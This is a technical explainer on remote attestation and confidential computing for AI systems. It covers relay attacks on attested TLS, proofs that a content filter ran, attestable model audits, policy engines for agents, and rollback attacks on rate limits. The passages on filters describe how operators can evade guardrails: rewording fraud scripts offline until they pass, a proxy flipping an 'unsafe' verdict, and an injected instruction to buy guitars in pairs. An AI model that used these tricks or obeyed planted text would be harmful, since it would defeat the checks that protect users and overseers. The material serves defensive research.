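Model weights need similar care, since they are usually too large to include in the image. Meta stored its models in a Python format called pickle, which can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file, so code hidden in a weights file could have taken over the enclave. Meta switched to software that doesn't load pickle files.

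### Tying the report to an input and an output

The checks so far cover the machine and its software, but they don't show that the enclave produced a particular audio clip. A licensee could make a clip with another program and present it alongside a genuine report.

To prevent this, the enclave computes a hash of the input and output together:

d = Hash(x, r)

Here x is the input, r is the output and d is the result. The enclave places d in a field of the report called report data, which exists for this purpose. The processor signs that field without interpreting it. Anyone who has x, r and the report can recompute d and compare it with the signed value. For the voice-cloning tool, x would include the script, the voice sample and the consent record, and r would be the finished audio. If the relying party sent a nonce, the enclave can include it in the hash too. The program also has to mark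 where x ends and r begins, because otherwise two different pairs could form the same string of bytes and have the same hash.

Bicakci proposes a fuller record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The record links the hash of the original application, the hash of the cleaned-up text given to the model, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the output. It includes the original's hash because the agency prepares the text before it enters the enclave. Without that hash, someone could delete a paragraph beforehand, and the enclave would still produce a valid attestation for scoring the shortened version.

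Changes after the output leaves the enclave cause the opposite problem. If a publisher converts an audio clip to another format, its hash no longer matches, even though nobody was dishonest. An audiobook platform would also need the original file, or a way to do the conversion inside the enclave.

The relying party also has to check that the field isn't empty. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a security advisory about Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves. Its software for checking AMD reports could accept one with empty or missing report data. Such a report can have a genuine signature and measurement, but nothing connects it to the exchange in which it appears.

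### Tying the report to a connection

Before sending a secret, the relying party has to know that the enclave is at the other end of the connection. Most systems use TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar et al., 2026) points out that TLS authentication establishes trust in the other side's network identity but gives no assurance about its software or hardware. Attested TLS therefore adds an attestation report.

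A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange, written g^x. The server answers with its own half, g^y. Each side can then compute the shared secret g^xy, but an eavesdropper who saw both halves cannot. The server next sends its certificate and uses the matching private key to sign everything exchanged so far. Finally, both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the application's data. Many designs use intra-handshake attestation, which means they send the attestation report during this handshake, together with the certificate.

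A relay attack is simple if the report contains only the client's nonce. The attacker answers the client's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave, and passes the enclave's report back to the client. Every check succeeds, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine.

Adding a hash of the enclave's public key to the report makes the attack much harder. The attacker can still obtain a report, but can't sign the handshake without the enclave's private key. If that key leaks, the attacker can sign the handshake, forward the client's nonce to the enclave and return a fresh report that contains the matching hash. The attacker then reads the client's data and passes it to the real service, so the client gets the expected answer and doesn't detect the attack.

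Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven ways of tying a report to a connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for possible attacks, and included an attacker who has obtained the enclave's TLS private key. For each method, they tested whether a client that accepts the enclave's report always shares each of three secrets with the enclave: the Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy, the key that encrypts the end of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the application's data. The last matters most because it protects whatever the client sends.

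| What the report contains | Same shared secret (g^xy)? | Same handshake key? | Same application key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| Server's public key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | No | No | No |
| A value derived from the client's opening message, alone or with the nonce, or with both nonce and public key | Yes | No | No |
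| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

No method ensured that both sides had the same application key, and the order of the handshake helps explain why. The application key depends on all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, but the server sends its report before that, so the report can't include a key that doesn't exist yet.

The researchers reported the flaw in Cocos AI to the affected vendor in October 2025, and it received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The CVE's title refers to "extracted ephemeral TLS keys", so the attacker first has to steal a key. A bug in the enclave's code might expose it, or the operator might supply the key from outside, where others can copy it. Sardar and colleagues also mention a fault in some AMD processors that returned insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, which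 could make a key guessable.

The same researchers tend to overstate the number of separate problems. Their September 2026 draft lists 14 published entries, but three of them describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and another concerns container images that someone could swap without detection, which has little to do with handshakes. The draft is also an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. The central result is better supported. The paper behind it passed peer review for ESORICS, a security conference, and several vendors have confirmed the problem. A working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its own prototype in July 2026, and the company Privasys abandoned intra-handshake attestation in September.

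### Was Meta's fix enough?

Trail of Bits accepted Meta's nonce fix in May 2025. In August 2026, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) listed Meta's system as vulnerable and placed it under the weakest method, which uses only the client's TLS nonce. That classification doesn't match the audit, in which Hess and colleagues found that the attestation report already contained a hash of the server's public key before Meta's fix added the nonce. The September version of Sardar's draft moved Meta's updated specification to the method that combines a nonce with the public key, but still called it vulnerable.

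The two assessments are compatible because they concern different attacks. Trail of Bits was worried about someone who steals a key once and then presents the same old report indefinitely, which the nonce prevents. The formal analysis covers someone who has the key and can still reach an enclave that uses it. The nonce doesn't stop this attacker, who can get a new report for each one. The fix therefore limits how long a stolen key is useful to the time that some enclave continues to use it.

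How long a stolen key stays useful depends on the implementation. NCC Group's findings included a TLS key stored unencrypted inside the virtual machine and certificates that lasted too long. An enclave that replaced its key every few minutes would give a thief little time. A dishonest operator would still have an advantage over most attackers. It runs the enclave on its own machines and can forward as many nonces as it likes, so its only difficulty would be stealing the key.

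Trail of Bits now recommends going beyond the nonce, to a value derived from the messages of the handshake itself.

### Repairing attested TLS

The simplest fix is to finish the handshake first and attest afterwards. By then both sides have their final keys, so the enclave can put a value derived from the completed handshake into its report. An attacker in the middle has one connection with the client and a different one with the enclave, so the values don't match. Sardar believes that this method alone can tie the report to the application key. It takes an extra exchange of messages, but the relying party can repeat it during a long connection, which is useful because an old report is weak evidence of the enclave's current state. Other IETF contributors have proposed attesting both during and after the handshake, but Sardar argues that this adds complexity without adding protection.

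Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that many designs use one long-lived key both to prove the service's identity and to link the report to the connection, so a single theft defeats both checks. Their system, TLSLatch, attests g^y, the server's half of the key exchange, which the server creates anew for each connection. An attacker who has stolen the certificate's private key still doesn't know y, so they can't compute the shared secret. Software on the client's machine holds back outgoing data until it has verified the report. Existing programs need no changes. On a server with Chinese-made Hygon processors, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a design that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

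The key-release procedure described earlier doesn't rely on TLS to protect the voice model's key. The key server encrypts that key with the temporary public key in the enclave's report, so a relay can pass the messages along but can't decrypt the reply. An attacker who stole the temporary private key could still decrypt it, so the enclave should create a new key pair for each request and delete it immediately afterwards.

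None of these repairs helps if the attacker controls an enclave that the client would accept anyway. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura earlier described diversion attacks, which send a client to a wrong machine that can produce an acceptable report. To resist them, the client has to check the service's identity and whether the chip is on the permitted list, as well as the measurement. Sardar and colleagues later analyzed a version of the protocol that they had already repaired against diversion attacks, and still found relay attacks.

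### Releasing the secret

If any check fails, the relying party should send nothing. The WhatsApp client closes the connection, but Hess and colleagues found that a service inside Meta's servers could start even if a separate program's check of the model files against the public log had failed. Meta made the service depend on the check and tested that it no longer starts when the check fails. Trail of Bits believes that many of the issues it found would have been found earlier if Meta had tested what happens when components misbehave. For the voice-cloning tool, that means sending reports with old nonces, outdated firmware, debugging switched on or empty report data to the key server, and confirming that it rejects each one.

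A report that passes every check shows which code started, on what type of machine, and which input, output or connection the report belongs to. It does not show that the code is any good. In Bicakci's words, remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". Someone has to read the code and test the fraud filter before putting the enclave's measurement on the approved list. The measurement is also only as reliable as the processor's start-up, which some attacks by the host can corrupt.

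A report also doesn't show where the machine is. AMD's certificate identifies the chip but not the building, so a licensee could promise to keep the chip in a guarded data centre but run it in its own workshop instead. Researchers have proposed ways to prove a machine's location, mainly to defend against people who can open its case.

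## Proving that a content filter ran

An operator can use attestation to show its customers that a content filter checked each response. In 2026, Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that does this for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and tools such as web search to carry it out. A guardrail is a filter or set of rules that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs.

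The system is meant for agents that a developer runs as an online service, such as a bot in a chat app. Publishing the whole agent would let users check for a filter, but the agent's instructions may be a trade secret. The system therefore has to keep the agent private while proving that the filter ran.

### A public filter around a private agent

The design splits the software in two. The public part is a wrapper program that contains the filter and its settings, and the private part is the developer's agent.

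1. The developer loads the wrapper into an enclave, and the hardware measures it.
2. The wrapper then takes in the agent as a secret input, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent under the filter's supervision and obtains a response.
4. The enclave returns the response with an attestation report, which contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the message and response.
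5. The user verifies the report against the published source code, the message and the response.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run many kinds of tools, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach a language model only through a small local server, which applies the filter to every input, tool call and output.

In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and supplies a report. The demonstration's report covers only the response, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine "No" as the answer to a different question. The full design prevents this by hashing both the question and the response.

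### Tampering tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every case, because the measurement, the signature or the hash no longer matched. The tests show that the researchers had put the parts together correctly, but they are weak evidence that the system would stop a skilled attacker, who would leave the code and the reports alone and look for content that the unmodified filter lets through.

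The speed tests used two filters. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, labels text as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran it on examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. Loki, a fact checker, picks out the claims in a response and searches the web for evidence.

| Task | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
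| Responding to ToxicChat messages | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Responding to factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Most of the delay comes from encryption and the proxies that connect the enclave to the network. Chatbot users would barely notice the delay, except with Loki, where it adds more than four seconds to an already slow check.

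The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without a TEE. This adds about $130 a month. A Nitro enclave needs the larger machine because it has to hold its entire system in memory, including a Linux kernel and all the software libraries. The ratio is so high partly because the language models run elsewhere, which leaves the small machine with very little to do. A voice-cloning company that already rents a GPU server wouldn't see its costs rise 18-fold.

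### What a valid proof leaves open

Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in these tests. At that rate, about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe items would pass, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it. Also, 41% of the content it flagged as unsafe was safe. Loki did better at its own task but missed about a fifth of the non-factual content.

Attestation doesn't change any of these figures. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a TEE will faithfully execute flawed behaviour. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should interpret or advertise their system as proof of safety.

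The 54% is also probably too optimistic for a dishonest operator, who can choose content that gets past the filter. Users have to be able to compute the wrapper's measurement, so the filter has to be public, and the operator can download it and test content against it in private. Suppose a licensee of the voice-cloning tool wants a clip of a supposed grandson asking for bail money. It could have a language model write 500 versions of the script, run them all through its own copy of the filter, and send the enclave one that passed. Nobody else would see the other 499. If the filter's weights are also public, the licensee can calculate which wording changes lower the script's score instead of guessing.

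Jin and colleagues reply that users should ask for proof that a "best-practice" filter ran, one that the community would choose on the basis of research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break it. A list of accepted filters would protect users from anyone who publishes a filter that approves everything and then truthfully proves that it ran. Most users won't read the source code to check for this themselves.

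It would do less about operators who search for gaps. If most agents used the same filter, a script that got past it would work on all of them. Public scrutiny works well for encryption methods because their security depends on a secret key, which a published filter doesn't have. Someone would also have to maintain the list and, when testers found a weakness, fix the filter, publish a new measurement and persuade relying parties to reject the old one. Jin and colleagues don't say who would do this.

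The voice-cloning developer has a better option, because it is the relying party and already knows what its filter contains. It can keep the filter secret by encrypting its weights and releasing them to the enclave with the voice model. The licensee would then have to try each wording on the enclave itself, and the developer could count refused scripts towards the daily limit of 20. That would greatly slow the search, provided the limit holds. But an audiobook platform or a regulator couldn't inspect the filter and would have to take someone's word for its quality.

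### Code that arrives after the measurement

Loading the agent after the measurement keeps it private, but the report then contains no information about the agent. This is dangerous if the agent can run commands inside the enclave. A malicious developer could load an agent that switches off the filter, or one that gets the enclave's attestation service to sign text that never went through the filter, and the report would still pass every check.

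Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text at this stage, such as the agent's instructions, which the enclave never runs as code. Any tools would then have to be part of the public, measured program, which would also need to be free of bugs that let text trigger commands. The restriction is sensible, but a developer whose agent depends on custom code would have to publish the code or leave it out. If licensees want to add their own plug-ins, the voice-cloning developer faces a similar choice and should probably refuse.

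### Models that run somewhere else

In the experiment, neither the agent's language model nor Llama Guard 3 ran inside the enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a go-between. The report therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the verdict that came back, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the verdict. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust OpenRouter and the company hosting the filter, as well as AWS. According to Jin and colleagues, the wrapper can at least check that it is connected to the genuine service, and users can decide whether to trust that service.

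In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that such a go-between ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model's provider, so it can read and change the whole exchange. The customer can't tell the provider's response from a substitute. The go-between could therefore defeat a content filter by changing one word of its response, from "unsafe" to "safe".

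Xie and colleagues built a version that runs the 851 lines of message-handling code in an enclave, which the customer checks before sending anything. This version adds about 6 milliseconds per request. The customer no longer has to trust the go-between, but must still trust the provider and its model.

Running the filter inside the enclave would also remove the need to trust the provider, but this is very slow on an enclave without a GPU. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters, the same number as Llama Guard 3, in a Nitro enclave. Its speed was 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

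A GPU with its own TEE is much faster. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran a model of that size on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with Intel TDX, then on the same hardware without protection. The throughput overhead was 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 at once. Allen and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown, under 7%, for a model of this size. The workload probably explains much of the difference. Protection mainly slows the movement of data between processor and GPU, so it matters most when the GPU has little to compute.

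A filter typically reads a short text and returns a word or two, so the most relevant measurement is the delay before the first token. This delay rose by 11% for long inputs and 38% for short ones, so the increase for a filter is likely to be close to the higher figure. That seems acceptable for a voice-cloning tool, where generating the audio is likely to take longer than checking the script. Schambach and colleagues also found that attesting the processor and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds, so a service would want to attest them when it starts rather than for every clip.

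### Attesting a safety test instead

*Attestable Audits* ties a test result to the hash of the model, so the result proves something about the model rather than about each response. The model's provider sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions, each after checking the enclave's report. This keeps the auditor from seeing the weights and the provider from training the model on the questions. The test runs in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, so that malicious code from either side can't tamper with the result.

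When someone later uses the audited model, a second enclave returns a report that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In the enclave, the model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. It gave toxic responses to 2.4% of the prompts in the toxicity test, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed version.

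| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the ordinary machine with the GPU. The researchers expect GPU TEEs to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. Even the present cost may be acceptable for an audit, which a provider needs only once for each version of a model.

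An audit score is an average, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular response is toxic. A toxicity rate of 2.4%, for example, means only that 12 of 500 responses were toxic. A proof from Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, applies to a particular response, although the filter may have judged that response wrongly. The audit also has to be repeated whenever the provider changes the model, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail lets a developer change the agent at any time.

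Compression also creates a gap between the model tested and the model served. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a version that stores each weight with fewer bits. Their protocol lets a provider prove that it made the small version from the full one, then serve the full one while citing the small one's score. The two versions can behave differently, so a relying party should ask for a test of the model it will use.

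The voice-cloning developer could combine the two designs. An auditor would keep a secret collection of fraud scripts, run the developer's filter on them inside an enclave and publish the share it caught. An audiobook platform would then know that a particular filter had checked a clip, and how well that filter did on a test its developer had never seen. Both the filter and the test could stay secret. The score would still overstate how well the filter works against a licensee who keeps rewording a script until it passes.

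### Protecting the whole agent

If an agent can send emails or spend money, its actions need checking as well as its text. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that checks both. Omega puts the agents, their language model and a policy engine into one confidential virtual machine, using AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its TEE switched on. Because the model runs inside, there is no outside model provider to trust. The agents run at a lower privilege level than the policy engine, so they can execute code but cannot alter the engine.

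The engine checks each request to a tool or another agent before it goes out. Its rules can list the permitted servers and functions, restrict what the agent passes to them, cap the number of calls, or require the user's approval. In one test, a user asks for a guitar, but an attacker has planted text telling the agent that guitars must be bought in pairs. A rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second. Rules like this compare names and numbers, so they avoid the kind of errors Llama Guard 3 makes, but they can't recognise a fraud script by its meaning.

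Bodea and colleagues tried five types of attack, including stealing data and changing the amount of a bank transfer. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without rules and never with them. But the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so the result shows that the engine enforces the rules it has, not that a developer would think of the right ones in advance. For the altered bank transfer, stopping the attack also depends on the user noticing the wrong amount and refusing.

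The rules didn't fully restore the agents' usefulness either. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of tasks under normal conditions. Planted text reduced this to 71%, and the rules raised it to 81%.

Omega was 7% slower than a system that used ordinary virtual machines, and 36% slower than one that used containers, a lighter form of isolation. Checking a rule took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time for a request. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse those results, and attesting each input and output then takes about 0.2 seconds.

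The prototype lacked the privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the policy engine. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that adding them would slow the system by at most 0.03%. The speed figures are therefore probably about right, but the experiments didn't test whether an agent could break into the engine.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2026) protects an agent on the user's own device by using Arm CCA to put the agent, the language model and third-party apps into separate confidential virtual machines. Each company checks its own virtual machine before sending its code or model there, so the companies don't have to trust one another or the device's operating system. The protected agents ran at most 5.15% slower than ordinary programs on the same device.

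Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board because no commercial hardware with Arm CCA was available. A chatbot response from a 1-billion-parameter model took almost five minutes on the board, and the percentage might be different on a real phone. AgenTEE protects the companies' secrets but has no policy engine, so a developer who wanted to enforce a rule would have to build it into the agent's virtual machine.

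Forough and colleagues call Omega one of the more complete designs in their survey, but they found no established system that protects an agent from end to end. Protection stops when an agent sends data to an outside service, and even an attested tool can return harmful instructions.

A rule that allows only one purchase also depends on the engine keeping a record of the first. The fraud filter may need records too, because a licensee could split the bail-money script into three clips, each harmless by itself, and join them afterwards. To detect this, the enclave would have to store each account's earlier scripts in a file, and a host that can replace that file with an older copy could erase the scripts added since.

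## Keeping a rate limit when the host can restore old state

Restarting the enclave doesn't affect the fraud filter, but it erases the count of clips each account has made today. The enclave therefore has to store the count elsewhere, usually on the host's disk. Agent systems have the same problem with their records. Bodea and colleagues require an agent's action log to be fresh, as well as secret and unaltered.

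Sealing doesn't stop the operator from restoring an old count. If the operator restores a sealed count of zero k times in a day, an account can make 20(k + 1) clips, because it gets 20 at the start and another 20 after each restoration. Nine restorations give 200 clips. The operator could also run n copies of the enclave side by side, each starting from zero, and get 20n clips without restoring anything. Ten copies with nine restorations each would produce 2,000 clips. All of them could carry valid attestation reports, because the approved code made them.

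The messaging app Signal already uses enclaves to enforce this kind of limit. Users can back up a secret key under a short PIN, and the enclaves restrict the number of wrong guesses. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes how a dishonest cloud provider could get around such a limit if the count were stored on disk. The provider would make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so it protects very little without the limit.

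### Three ways to undo a count

In a state rollback, the operator gives an enclave old sealed data. *Chimera* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines are as exposed to this as smaller enclaves. The operator may not need an old copy, because if the enclave treats a missing file as a first start, deleting the file resets the rate limit's count to zero.

Forking splits an enclave's history, so that different requests meet different versions of it. Rollback and cloning, which means running several copies of the same enclave at once, are two ways to do this. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, explain that SGX prevents anyone from copying a running enclave's memory, but not from starting a second enclave with the same program on the same machine. Both enclaves can open the same sealed files, and Intel acknowledges that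 SGX cannot tell them apart.

Code-version rollback means running an old release of the program to exploit a bug that the developer has since fixed. Researchers have done this with outdated trusted applications on phones. If version 1 of the voice-cloning tool failed to count very short clips, a dishonest licensee would want to keep running it. The developer's key server can remove the old measurement from its approved list, but this works only if the enclave must request the model's key from the server every time it starts. If version 1 sealed the key to the licensee's disk, it can read the key back without contacting the server.

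### Telling when a day has passed

The enclave can't rely on the host's clock either, because an operator could move it forward a day after every 20 clips and never reach the limit.

Newer hardware can at least measure elapsed time. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel removed the trusted timer from SGX in 2020. But *TriHaRd* (2025) describes protected tick counters in both main types of confidential virtual machine. If a hypervisor tries to shift the counter under Intel TDX, the hardware detects the change and raises an error when the virtual machine resumes. AMD's version gives each virtual machine a counter that rises steadily whatever the hypervisor does. Neither counter provides the date, and an enclave that has just restarted can't determine how long it was off.

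The enclave therefore must get the date from outside, for example from a server run by the developer. The enclave sends a nonce, and the server signs the nonce together with the time. The tick counter can then measure the rest of the day. The operator can delay the server's reply, but that only makes the enclave's clock slow. The operator might then use up clips left over from the previous day, but it can't get more clips than the total allowed for the days that have passed.

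### Counters in hardware

The enclave can detect an old file by comparing it with a monotonic counter. If the counter is at 6 when the enclave saves its table of clip counts, the enclave raises it to 7 and seals the number 7 in the same file as the table. When the enclave restarts, it checks that the two numbers match. If the counter is at 7 and the file contains a 3, the file is old and the enclave rejects it. A single counter can protect every account because all the clip counts are in one file.

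Intel used to provide such counters for SGX, and *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested them. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and reading one took 60 to 140. That delay would hardly matter for a voice clip. Wear is a bigger problem, because the memory that held the counters became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. One write every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in three days. A licensee with 1,000 accounts that all reach their limit would make 20,000 clips a day and wear out the memory in less than eight weeks.

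The counters were also easy to delete. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard battery erased all of them. The enclave would then correctly refuse its old file, but if the licensee could set up a new counter, the clip count would start again from zero.

A developer can't rely on these counters today. Briongos and colleagues note that they are unavailable for SGX in the cloud, and *CVM-Store* (2026) says that confidential virtual machines have none and must rely on another trusted party for freshness.

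### A crash between two writes

To save a count, the enclave must write to both the file and the counter, and the power can fail between the two writes. Suppose both stand at 7. If the enclave raises the counter to 8 and crashes before updating the file, its newest file still contains a 7. When it restarts, it can't distinguish this accident from a rollback, so it locks out an honest licensee.

The enclave could write the file first and raise the counter afterwards. If it crashes in between, the counter still matches the previous file, so the enclave can carry on from there. But this order allows a trick:

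1. The licensee asks for a clip on a dummy account. The enclave saves a file marked 8 that charges the dummy account, and the licensee crashes it before it raises the counter.
2. The licensee restarts the enclave from the file marked 7 and asks for a clip on the real account. The enclave saves another file marked 8, raises the counter to 8 and delivers the clip.
3. The licensee stops the enclave and restarts it with the first file marked 8. The numbers match, but the real account's clip has vanished from the record.

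Repeating this for every clip would defeat the limit completely, even though the counter never goes down.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) presented the first system to fully protect a program's state against this type of interference. Memoir records the program's requests in a hash chain, a list in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. It can keep the list on an untrusted disk, but it stores the latest hash in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most computers. Unlike a counter value, the hash identifies a particular request, so after a crash the program has to continue with the request it recorded, and the operator can't substitute another.

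*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) uses a counter instead of a hash chain and reduces wear to the theoretical minimum of one flipped bit per update. Both designs tie the program to one machine. Angel and colleagues point out that if the machine or its TPM fails, the program can't resume elsewhere, which is a serious drawback in a cloud.

All these systems detect rollbacks, but detection doesn't recover the latest data. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection, which prevents a program from ever running on old data, from rollback resistance, which also recovers enough data to continue. Detection is usually enough to enforce a rate limit, since an operator who triggers it only stops its own service. But it also stops the service of an honest licensee whose disk fails. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents Rebound, a system that blocks malicious rollbacks but allows those authorised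 by a policy, such as recovery from a corrupted file. The voice-cloning developer could sign a permission to restore yesterday's backup, on condition that every account's clip allowance for today counts as already used.

### Saving before or after serving

The enclave also has to decide when to save relative to delivering the audio. If it saves first, a crash can charge an account for a clip that never arrives. If it delivers first, a crash can make it forget a clip that did arrive. To reduce delay and wear, it could save once for every b clips, which multiplies the effect of a crash by b. With a limit of 20 and b = 5, the choices are:

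| When the enclave saves | Saves per 20 clips | What one crash can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before each clip | 20 | Charge for 1 clip that never arrives |
| After every 5 clips | 4 | Forget 5 clips that did arrive |
| Before every 5 clips, reserving all 5 | 4 | Charge for 5 clips that never arrive |

Saving after every five clips is reasonable when the operator wants to avoid crashes. But an operator trying to evade the limit could crash the enclave after every fifth clip, just before the save, and the count would stay at zero. With reservations, crashing never gives the operator an uncounted clip, and m crashes can lose it up to 5m clips from its allowance. A developer enforcing a limit should therefore always save first and, if saving for every clip is impractical, reserve clips in blocks.

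Storage systems built for ordinary use tend to make the other choice. *CVM-Store* groups its writes into epochs and registers each epoch with an outside trusted counter. A crash loses at most one epoch in the stricter mode and can lose two in the faster mode. The host can exploit this by returning the machine to the last registered epoch. A voice-cloning enclave could still use such a system if it held back each clip until the epoch that recorded it was registered. Customers would wait slightly longer, but no delivered clip could disappear from the count.

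### Spreading the count over several machines

ROTE uses a group of machines to keep a reliable counter when no single machine can. Whenever an enclave updates its state, it sends a new counter value to enclaves on other machines, which hold the value in memory and confirm it. The first enclave continues once enough of them have confirmed. After a restart, it gets the latest value from the group and compares it with its file. Updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, and they don't wear out any hardware.

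The group needs f + 2u + 1 machines to tolerate f compromised processors and u unreachable machines. The u counts twice because some machines may miss an update and different ones may be offline when the enclave reads the value. With this many machines, at least one honest machine that has the latest value can still respond. For example, a group needs four machines to tolerate one compromised processor and one unreachable machine.

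Matetic and colleagues state that the only way left to violate integrity is to reset every machine in the group to its initial state. A licensee that owns the whole group can do this, which returns the count to zero. The developer can reduce this danger by placing some of the machines with other companies. It can also keep the model's key out of the initial state, so that a group that has lost everything has to ask the key server for the key again, and repeated requests would soon look suspicious.

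ROTE also has trouble when machines join and leave, which happens constantly in a cloud. Nimble's main contribution is a safe way to replace them. Nimble stores data in ledgers, which are lists that programs can only add to, and keeps them in an ordinary cloud storage service that nobody has to trust. A few small enclaves called endorsers hold the latest entry of each ledger in memory. To read its state after a restart, a program sends a nonce, and a majority of the endorsers must sign the nonce together with the latest entry. Endorsers have no command to return to an earlier entry.

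To add an entry, the program specifies the position it expects the entry to take. For a large file, it saves the file in ordinary storage and puts only a hash in the ledger. If it crashes between those two steps, the stored file is one position ahead of the ledger, and the program finishes adding the hash when it restarts. It can safely retry because only one entry can take each position. The trick with the dummy account fails because the two files marked 8 have different hashes and the ledger contains only one of them.

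Angel and colleagues ran three endorsers in AMD confidential virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, in separate parts of a region. Nimble's speed depended on the storage service:

| Storage | Typical time to add an entry | Entries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast store in memory, with no backup copy | Under 2.5 ms | About 50,000 |
| Azure Table, copied to several sites | 30 to 40 ms | About 2,600 |

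With Azure Table, the slowest requests sometimes took up to 2 seconds, but 2,600 entries a second would still let more than 11 million voice-cloning accounts make 20 clips a day each, if they spread their requests evenly. Replacing all three endorsers stopped the service for 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. Nimble's trusted part is about 2,300 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for ROTE and 55,500 for CCF, a Microsoft system that does a similar job and much more. Angel and colleagues also proved mathematically that Nimble's core protocol is safe.

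The proof assumes that the endorsers' hardware works. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to replay an enclave's live memory, as the DDRop attack does, which would return the endorser itself to an earlier state. For a developer who distrusts its licensee, a simpler danger is that the licensee could start a new copy of Nimble with an empty ledger. To prevent this, the enclave's measured code must contain the identity of the approved Nimble service and the name of the ledger, or the developer must supply them.

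*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes Signal's newest system, which keeps the PIN counts only in the memory of a group of enclaves, so there is no sealed file to restore. The group also guards against an attacker who can roll back the memory of a few machines. In an ordinary replicated database, two majorities may share only one machine, and if someone rolls that machine back, it will approve a second, conflicting record. Signal requires larger quorums, so that any two share more than s machines, where s is 2 in its own service. With seven machines, for example, five must agree, so any two quorums share at least three.

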